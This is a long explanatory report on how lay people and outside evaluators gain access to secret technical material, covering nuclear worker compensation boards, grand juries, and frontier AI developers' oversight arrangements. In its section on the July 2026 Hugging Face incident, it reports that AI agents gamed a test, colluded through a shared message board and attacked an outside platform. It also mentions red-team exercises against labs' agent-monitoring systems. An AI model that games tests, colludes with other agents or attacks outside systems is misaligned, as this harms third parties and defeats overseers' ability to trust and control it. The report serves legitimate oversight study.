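# Lay oversight bodies with access to classified or secret technical information

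## Lay reviewers, kinds of secret and the rules that let people see them

In lay oversight of secret technical information, people who are not experts in a subject review technical material that the public may not see. Jurors do this when they hear a lawsuit over a stolen manufacturing process. The US government has also seated workers and citizens on panels that deal with nuclear weapons plants and the destruction of chemical weapons, and some of them could see more than the public could. The question of lay access also arises with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because their developers do not publish everything they know about the models and their safety.

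The Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health, one such panel, met in a hotel in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on 25 January 2006. It advises the US government on compensation for people who fell ill after working in the nuclear weapons complex. Groups of workers can petition to join a "Special Exposure Cohort", whose members may receive compensation for certain cancers without an estimate of their individual radiation doses. A group can qualify if officials cannot estimate its members' doses accurately enough. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) evaluates each petition, the board reviews that evaluation, and the secretary of health and human services decides.

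Lewis Wade, the board's executive secretary, then relayed a message from the health department, according to a transcript on the website of the CDC, the public health agency that includes NIOSH. If officials could reconstruct the doses well enough from classified records, the health secretary had no authority to grant a petition on the ground that the public could not see those records. James Melius, a board member, objected that many members, "if not all", would have no access to them either, and so could not meaningfully review NIOSH's work. A lawyer for the department replied that members could get security clearances, and Wade added that some already had them.

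### Who counts as lay

A lay member is a person on a review body who was not chosen for professional expertise in its technical subject. Lay members may still know a great deal about the subject, and practical experience can also be useful. When the chair asked at Oak Ridge whether workers stationed at the Pacific bomb tests had worn their radiation badges around the clock, the Defense Department's specialist did not know. Robert Presley, a board member who had worked at the Nevada Test Site, could at least say that people there wore their badges everywhere, at all hours.

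A trial jury is the familiar example of an all-lay body. The parties call experts as witnesses, but the jurors decide alone. The radiation board is a mixed body, whose lay members sit and vote with experts. The U.S. Code's *Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health*, the provision that created it, requires a balance of "scientific, medical, and worker perspectives". American committees that approve research on human subjects are also mixed, because each must have at least one member whose main concerns lie outside science. Other lay bodies have expert advisers. In a citizens' assembly, for instance, residents hear from specialists, question them and then vote without them.

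These types tend to handle secrets differently. Every juror sees whatever evidence the judge admits. A mixed body can easily let a few members with clearances, often the professionals, read the file while the rest take their word for it. An advised body can similarly leave the reading to its adviser, who may become the only person on its side to have read any of the secret material.

### Three kinds of secret

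Classified information is information that a government restricts by law on national security grounds. Barack Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets out the main American rules. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories (including weapons systems, intelligence methods and infrastructure vulnerabilities), and the official can describe the damage to national security that its release could reasonably cause. The level rises with the expected harm, from Confidential to Secret to Top Secret. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The Atomic Energy Act separately governs nuclear weapons information, which it calls Restricted Data. Access to the most sensitive Restricted Data requires a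 Q clearance from the Department of Energy.

The official who classified a document can declassify it, and so can that official's successor or supervisor. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, can also require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years, with exemptions for information that would help somebody build weapons of mass destruction, among other things. Leaked information stays classified even after a newspaper publishes it, so a lay member with a clearance may have to keep silent about a fact that is already public. Under the order, people who lawfully hold classified information, including lay members, should challenge a classification that they believe in good faith to be improper. Agencies must offer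 them an impartial review, an appeal to an interagency panel and protection from retribution.

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law protects the owner's advantage over competitors, which the owner can give up by publishing. Rivals may also discover the same information independently. Courts and regulators can compel an owner to show them a trade secret, usually on terms that keep it from everyone else. The executive order bans classifying information to hide embarrassment, but the federal definition of a trade secret includes no similar ban. Federal law does protect a person who reports a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. Much of what AI companies withhold is commercial information of this sort. Some information about their models may also be classified, because a White House order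 of June 2026 directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities.

Secrecy of proceedings protects how a body works, regardless of how sensitive its documents are. The clearest case is the federal grand jury, a group of citizens who investigate possible crimes and decide whether the evidence justifies a charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grand Jury Secrecy* gives the usual reasons for the practice: it helps prevent suspects from fleeing or pressuring jurors, encourages witnesses to speak more fully, and spares innocent people the harm of a public accusation. When a grand jury examines an ordinary invoice, the secrecy rule mainly protects the fact that the jurors looked at it.

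Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure binds grand jurors, interpreters, court reporters, transcribers and government attorneys to secrecy, as McKnight (2020) notes in the *Duke Law Journal*. It does not bind witnesses, who may talk. The D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, repeated its earlier view that disclosure "is the exception and not the rule", and that Rule 6(e) sets out who may receive the information and on what conditions. Other courts have authorised disclosures that the rule does not mention. In *Keeping Secrets*, McKnight argues that the rule's text and history weigh against such disclosures, but regards the law as unsettled and proposes an amendment that would explicitly give judges the power to authorise them.

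### The tools of access

A security clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to receive classified information. The holder may not pass that information to anyone who lacks the same eligibility. The statute behind the radiation board guarantees members the chance to apply and sets a target of 180 days for the Department of Energy to decide. Larry Elliott of NIOSH told the board that his staff and contractors had waited nine months to a year, though some who had held a clearance before waited about six months. A petition can easily arrive and need a decision while a member is still waiting for clearance.

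The need-to-know rule limits even a cleared person to the secrets that the task requires. Under the 2009 executive order, a person must be found eligible for access, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. *Access to Classified Information*, the older White House order that governs government employees' clearances, sets the same three conditions. Agencies may waive the need to know for historical researchers, former presidents and some former senior officials. Lay reviewers are not on that list, so somebody has to establish their need. Congress did part of this for the radiation board when it required the energy secretary to provide, "in accordance with law", any information that the board considers relevant, including Restricted Data. Even so, Melius worried at Oak Ridge that members with clearances might face further restrictions, and he recalled that NIOSH's own staff had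 faced some. Elliott disagreed, saying that a memorandum between the two departments had already settled the need to know.

Trade secrets involve no clearances. Reviewers usually sign a confidentiality undertaking, a promise not to disclose what they are shown, with penalties for breach. They can then read the material and, as a rule, discuss it with others who have signed. The other terms vary. One undertaking might cover a single document for a year, while another might require the reviewer to submit any future article for approval, as government nondisclosure agreements can. The owner of the secret often writes the terms, and so may also decide what counts as a breach until someone goes to court.

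A protective order is a court's or tribunal's order limiting who may see material and what they may do with it. In civil cases, federal judges can order that a trade secret stay hidden, or that only certain people see it in a certain way. A common version lets each side's outside lawyers and hired experts, but not its executives, read the other side's files. Unlike a private undertaking, a protective order is backed by a judge, who can punish a breach as contempt and can loosen the order if the owner has claimed too much secrecy.

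A closed session is a part of a hearing or meeting from which the organisers exclude the public. When a judge clears the gallery so that a witness can describe a secret process, the jurors stay. Advisory bodies have more difficulty closing a meeting, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act makes openness the default. At Oak Ridge, the health department's lawyer explained that unpublished documents from another agency would become public once the full board received them, unless the board went into closed session. A working group of a few members could look at them with NIOSH staff without making them public. Those documents were unfinished, not classified, so nobody needed a clearance to see them. The department's position on classified records was that a judge hearing a petitioner's lawsuit could read them alone, without the petitioner.

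People who cannot see an original document may be given a redacted or summarised version. Such versions are feasible because agencies must mark which portions of a document are classified and should, where practicable, put a small classified portion in a separate addendum. Under Wade's plan for the radiation board, members with Q clearances would read the records and then "report in summary to the Board". The weakness of this plan is that anyone who summarises classified information must carry the original classification forward, so a summary for uncleared colleagues can contain only what was already unclassified. Even a collection of unclassified facts may be classified if together they reveal something that the separate facts do not. Readers of a redacted page also cannot tell whether the missing line was a name or the reason for the decision.

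A cleared adviser is an expert who may see secret material on behalf of a body or party that may not. The contractor that checked NIOSH's technical work for the radiation board had staff with Q clearances, and Wade offered their services. Such an adviser can spot an error that no summary would show, but cannot explain it in full to the people who asked. A stark example is the special advocate in British courts, a lawyer who represents someone's interests in closed hearings and, after reading the secret evidence, may not discuss the case with that person without permission.

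### Meaningful sight

The officials at Oak Ridge and Melius were partly talking about different things. When the department's lawyer mentioned clearances, she meant getting hold of records. Melius was talking about reviewing a decision, which takes more than having the records. A lay body has meaningful access to a secret if it can get the document, understand it, ask for more, and say publicly what it concluded. If it can do only some of these, its access is partial.

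Reviewers have a document if they can read it in the form that the decision-makers used, even if only in a guarded room. Reviewers who see only a summary do not have the document, however good the summary is. Having a document is also different from understanding it. A page of exposure readings from workers' badges is of little use to a reader who does not know that some of the most exposed workers may have worn no badge. A well-written summary may be perfectly clear to people who would change their minds if they saw the original.

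The power to ask for more information matters because whoever assembles a file can mislead its readers using only true statements. Trial jurors have little of this power, since the parties choose the evidence and jurors can at most submit questions through the judge, if the judge allows it. On paper, the radiation board has a strong right to information, but people tend to ask only for what they suspect exists. Members of the public can request the declassification of a document if they describe it well enough for the agency to find it, but the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it exists if its existence is itself classified.

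Federal grand jurors see the evidence directly and can subpoena more, but they must keep what came before them secret. The public usually learns of their conclusion when they vote to charge someone, but a decision not to charge may leave no public trace. Uncleared members of the radiation board were in nearly the opposite position, since they could speak freely about the records but had not read them.

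A panel could announce that it found a safety case unconvincing without publishing any of the technical evidence. Such a statement is more useful if the panel may give reasons and the owner of the secret cannot edit it first. Security officers may have good grounds to check a draft for classified details, but if a company can remove unwelcome conclusions along with its trade secrets, the panel is no longer free to say what it concluded.

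## What frontier AI developers withhold and who sees it now

In the autumn of 2026, AI developers faced the practical question of whether a company may edit its outside reviewers' conclusions. The reviewers wanted to publish their findings without asking permission, and the companies wanted to remove anything that might help a competitor. The dispute was about undisclosed model information, meaning what a developer knows about a frontier model and its safety but does not publish.

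### What the companies keep back

Developers usually test and use a new model internally before releasing it, and they never release some models. An overseer with access to an unreleased model could learn what it can do and whether it misbehaves while the public is still judging the company by an older one. The company's own test results would help an overseer who cannot run tests. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, use their most capable internal models. They also gave it raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it acts (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

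Companies also withhold parts of their risk assessments from the public. The full text can show how confident the company really was and what its staff doubted. Anthropic, for example, removed five passages from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on those passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) also read the unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and judged the company's redactions against four criteria.

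Incident logs contain transcripts of a model's actions, alerts from monitoring systems and the company's notes on its response to a failure. An overseer can use them to tell whether a publicised failure was isolated or part of a pattern. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that July was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

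Developers know about weaknesses in their safeguards that outsiders do not. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists two exercises in which reviewers attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. An overseer needs to know about such gaps to judge whether to trust a company's assurances. A detailed list of them is also an information hazard, meaning true information that people could use to do harm.

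Companies closely guard their training methods, including the data, code and rewards that shape a model's behaviour, because competitors would like to see them. Without this material, an overseer can describe what a model did but will struggle to explain it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

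Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that make a model work. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the company's safeguards. Specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can learn from the weights, but other overseers would gain little from a copy. Knowing how well the company protects the weights from theft would be more useful to them.

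Companies cannot always separate commercial secrets from safety evidence. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that information the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions. For instance, an accurate account of how a model learned to cheat may also describe a valuable training technique.

### Who sees it

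Directors have the widest formal access, because a company's board can ask its managers for almost anything. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that when OpenAI restructured, a nonprofit kept full control over safety and security decisions, and state attorneys general secured commitments about them. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors. In practice, directors and trustees depend heavily on what executives choose to share with them.

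Government institutes test models by agreement. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. It said it reported their findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant", which let it decide which findings to include. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has no statutory power to demand access to a model. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 set up a scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, but companies take part voluntarily, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

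Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a model or review a developer's safety evidence, have probably published the most about what they saw. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that thieves had stolen one of its keys for using public models and that attackers had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

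### The review of the Hugging Face attack

The review of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of outsiders examining a developer's internal records. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag" to prove it. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. They found one another through a shared software store and turned part of it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

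On 28 July METR suggested how outsiders should investigate such incidents. They should first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They should then look for the causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would address them. METR acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months.

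Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, arrived at OpenAI the next evening for a planned two-day stay. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), describes their terms in unusual detail. They took no fee but accepted free credits for running AI models and used roughly $400,000 worth.

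OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven specific questions about what the agents did and why. The review did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned fixes. The reviewers could therefore explain how the agents' reasoning led to the attack, which addressed much of the first half of METR's programme, but they could address little of the second half because they could not say whether OpenAI's response would prevent another attack.

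Within those limits, OpenAI gave the reviewers a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 unredacted transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. After a first draft, the reviewers had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They pointed out gaps in their second draft, so OpenAI had them return on 15 and 16 August and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. This brought their time on site to six days. The extra visits mattered because the reviewers could not tell what was missing until they had worked through the first batch.

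The transcripts were too long for the team to read in full, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details, or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The data also lacked a small part of the relevant activity. Even expert reviewers with raw evidence and a cooperative host had to take some of their findings from AI summaries.

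The publication terms were looser than those of many confidentiality agreements, but OpenAI had the final decision on what stayed secret. The reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed figures on the amount of data and part of one agent's name to protect intellectual property. The two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers where a redaction occurred. On the front page, the reviewers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text, but readers cannot verify this.

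OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the reviewers changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected their judgment when they edited the text and negotiated redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but the admission shows that reviewers who depend on future invitations may soften a report without being asked.

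METR published its report on 26 August. OpenAI released a separate report that drew partly on the team's findings, but the team had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

### What developers must tell governments

OpenAI could dictate these terms because no law required it to give METR access. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require developers to disclose some of the information they withhold about their models, but most of these disclosures go to officials.

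The EU AI Act gives those officials the broadest powers. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested them, with exceptions for some open-source models, and must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with technical access that may extend to source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

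Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must protect it against intrusion. The duty of confidentiality applies to everyone involved, expert or not, so Article 78 would not by itself prevent a lay person from seeing what companies hand over.

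California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments for each new frontier model. They do not have to hire third-party evaluators, but they must say how far they involved any. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, which gives the state some information about models the public has never used.

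Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, so a break-in that hurts nobody may go unreported. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security in their published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents.

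New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Agencies and courts can also compel developers to hand over documents they would never volunteer, though usually only after something has gone wrong. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers. California's lawsuit may force OpenAI to produce internal records.

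### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders more than these laws require. Both said they would host embedded evaluators, reviewers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access on 12 September, and the company spoke of "editorial independence" for assessors. Ten days after Altman's pledge, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) described the principles OpenAI wanted assessors to follow, one of which would give a company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them.

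On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It has four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports. The signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and each company can choose its own. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators say that without uniform rules they are in a weak position relative to the companies they assess.

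As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted confidential information redacted but did not want approval rights over whole reports.

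Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October. It is setting up three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Only evaluators in the top tier get employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares the arrangements, based on Reuters and the thezvi newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

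| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the internal access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Lowest tier, so Anthropic must approve publication |
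| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
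| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of a research team and chooses which staff the team may talk to. thezvi welcomed the assessments but pointed out that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. This rule protects employees and OpenAI from being quoted loosely, but it makes it hard for the public to learn of concerns raised only in conversation.

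The critics included three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for some form of inappropriate information-sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to speak to assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees and disclosing conflicts of interest, and the company says this is only the first phase.

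Anthropic faces a different complaint, over its business ties to an evaluator. The first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, which it will pay directly. Faculty is part of the consultancy Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess.

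### Whether lay people have a seat

None of these arrangements reserves a seat for a lay member, although some people have proposed it. The embedded evaluators are professional researchers. Under the EU AI Act, the independent experts the Commission appoints must have scientific or technical expertise in AI. The Act also creates an advisory forum with members from civil society, but gives it no right to developers' files. In California, the confidential filings go to emergency officials.

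Some company directors come closest to being lay overseers. When OpenAI gave its board's safety committee independent oversight powers in September 2024, the committee's four members included Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, who was presumably not chosen for her knowledge of machine learning. A director like her may be a lay member on a literal reading of this report's definition, but the company's own board picked her, she owes duties to the company, and she has no particular connection to the public. A company can meet the White House accord's requirement for a committee of independent directors without including anyone from outside business and government.

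Federal officials may consult some lay people. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is to coordinate with groups including consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, and report within 120 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring mentions no plan to show these groups confidential material. Jurors could see some of OpenAI's records if a lawsuit reached a jury trial, but only the evidence relevant to that case.

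### What lay panels on AI have worked from

Lay panels have nevertheless discussed AI policy in some depth. In November 2025, forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing to attend, and a weighted lottery picked forty with a mix of ages, cantons, education and political views.

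On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained AI's history, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, and the issues around open models and Swiss initiatives. Two members of the national parliament, Isabelle Chappuis and Gerhard Andrey, then discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty with the participants. The next day, speakers including Salathé and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ gave more presentations and took questions. The participants spent the rest of the time choosing five issues and drafting proposals.

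This was general background that an interested person could find in a library, and it contained no secret documents. The organisers' account includes no unreleased model, internal test result or incident log, and it names no AI developer among the speakers. The only confidentiality rule it mentions is one the participants set for their own group discussions, much like the secrecy of a jury room.

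The twenty proposals reflect that briefing. Participants asked for a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. They did not ask for access to developers' internal safety evidence or for any particular model to be tested. The only AI project they named was Apertus, an open language model built by Swiss public institutions, which publish its weights and training details. The survey suggests that indifference does not explain these omissions, since 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and only 10% trusted technology companies to develop it responsibly.

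Participants rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with. Neither result shows that the briefing was slanted. Still, an institute that develops AI gave the main introduction, and one of the proposals asked for lasting funding for that institute. A panel that relies on a single host for its facts cannot easily tell what the host has left out, which would be a more serious problem if the host were the company under review.

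A later event in Scotland used evidence in a similar way. In spring 2026, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public spent a day discussing AI with the help of experts, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Many of them attended as representatives of a sector, so it was not a lay panel in the Swiss sense. The university mentions no confidential material. The event's report asks the UK government to establish a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, with members chosen by lot, to give the public a continuing role in decisions.

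## The case for showing lay people secret technical material

The residents who met in Lausanne formed their views on AI without seeing any of developers' secret material. Some political theorists think lay people should know more than this before they judge a serious risk. On the direct access view, lay members read the secret material themselves. On the proxy view, they decide what to ask, and advisers with security clearance read the material and report back. Both views start from the idea that people who bear a risk should have a say in accepting it, and that their consent means little without the facts.

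Theorists developed most of this argument in debates about nuclear weapons, where governments keep many of the facts secret and a mistake could kill millions of their own people. Ploughshares, an American foundation that works against nuclear weapons, has published a blunt complaint that the United States maintains plans for mass killing "without the explicit consent of the citizens in this democracy".

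### Dahl's argument against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the argument its best-known theoretical basis in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He contrasted democracy with guardianship, Plato's idea that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Dahl chose nuclear weapons because he thought they made the strongest case for guardianship, since few subjects are as complex and none could harm so many people so badly. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he drew from the book, he argued that guardians would fail even on this subject.

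Decisions about nuclear weapons depend on moral questions, such as whether a government may threaten a nuclear war to prevent one, and whether it should retaliate after losing its own cities. Weapons experts have no special training in these questions, and Dahl suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense. He also doubted their technical judgment. When the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics relying largely on common sense correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Pentagon later proposed that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply.

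Some choices depend on which risks people prefer to take, and technical training cannot settle them even for a perfectly informed expert. Dahl imagined a choice between two nuclear strategies. The first would have a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely but would kill almost every American if it failed. The second would be much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. Dahl also cited John Stuart Mill's view that people are safe from harm by others only so far as they have the power to protect themselves, which is close to the principle that those who bear a risk should have a say in it.

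Dahl accepted that a democracy must leave many complex decisions to experts, but he was concerned about how it does so. In a passage that appears in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, he says people delegate a decision if they know enough to understand the terms on which they can safely hand it over. If they do not, they have "alienated" control, and guardians rule in practice even though the country still holds elections.

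To help citizens reach that level of understanding, Dahl proposed a "minipopulus" in *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), which again draws on the book. About a thousand randomly selected citizens would spend a year on one issue, meeting by telecommunications. Professional associations and learned societies would appoint, without government involvement, a committee of scholars to advise them. At the end of the year, the members would rank the main policy options. They would make no laws, but officials who disagreed with them would have to explain why. Dahl expected the result to represent what the whole public would prefer if it knew as much as the members did.

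### What Dahl says about secrecy

Secrecy plays a small part in Dahl's argument against guardians. In the 1985 lecture he remarks in passing that nuclear planners' mistakes tend to stay hidden from the public, perhaps until it is too late. But the argument rests on moral choice, uncertainty and the limits of expertise, so it would hold even if the government published every document.

Dahl had written more directly about secrecy in a 1953 essay on atomic energy. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, reprinted extracts from it in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016). Dahl argued that institutionalised secrecy had given a few people control over decisions of enormous consequence, but he thought that atomic energy presented choices beyond wide popular understanding and control, "secrecy or no". In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Sterre van Buuren reaches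 a similarly pessimistic conclusion by a different argument. She lists secrecy as one of several conflicts between nuclear weapons and democracy, and finds that no theory of what nuclear strategy requires makes the two sufficiently compatible.

Dahl wanted the best available knowledge to be "easily and universally accessible to all citizens", at several levels of difficulty, and he gave the members of his minipopulus no clearances or right to see anything else. An advocate of direct access can cite his claims that lay people are fit to judge moral and uncertain questions and that they need to understand the terms of any delegation, but Dahl does not argue that they should read classified files.

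### Guerrero's lottery

*National Insecurity* (2022), which the philosopher Alexander Guerrero labels a very early draft, begins with the idea that a government should be responsive, meaning that its policies should track what people believe and value and would change if those beliefs and values changed. It argues that elections produce responsive policy only if voters can monitor and judge their representatives. To do this, voters must understand the issue, know what their representative has done about it, and be able to tell whether it was good. When officials must handle a problem in secret, most voters will fail to meet at least one of these conditions, so elections will not make policy on that problem responsive.

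*On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Rahul Sagar, 2007) argues that public opinion can restrain a government only if people can form opinions without relying on that government, and that state secrecy takes this ability away.

Guerrero agrees that governments keep too many secrets. He asks, for example, why the legal reasoning that allows a president to order the killing of an American citizen abroad has to be confidential. But he expects some secrecy to remain necessary after every reform, and thinks digital storage may have increased how much is needed, because one leak can now release a vast number of files. Publication cannot make the government answerable for whatever must stay secret. His argument differs here from that of people who share his complaint but want the government to publish more.

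He also thinks that secret policy tends to go wrong in predictable ways. Politicians lose few votes by spending too much on security and may lose many by seeming weak. Officials whom voters cannot check are attractive targets for companies with money at stake. Lockheed Martin, for example, earned about $44 billion, or 94% of its revenue, from defence in 2011.

His remedy is a "lottocratic" institution, a body of citizens chosen by lottery to work on a single policy area. In his main example, 300 adults serve three-year terms, with a third leaving each year. They receive good pay and legal protection for their jobs. Experts disclose their own funding and employment, then explain the subject to the members, including its confidential parts. The body could make policy, veto it, or simply judge whether another institution's decision seemed good. Where secrecy allowed, members would also go home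 and discuss the issues at public meetings. Guerrero calls this a thought experiment. In a later book, which *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026) reviews, he extends it to a whole system of twenty single-issue legislatures.

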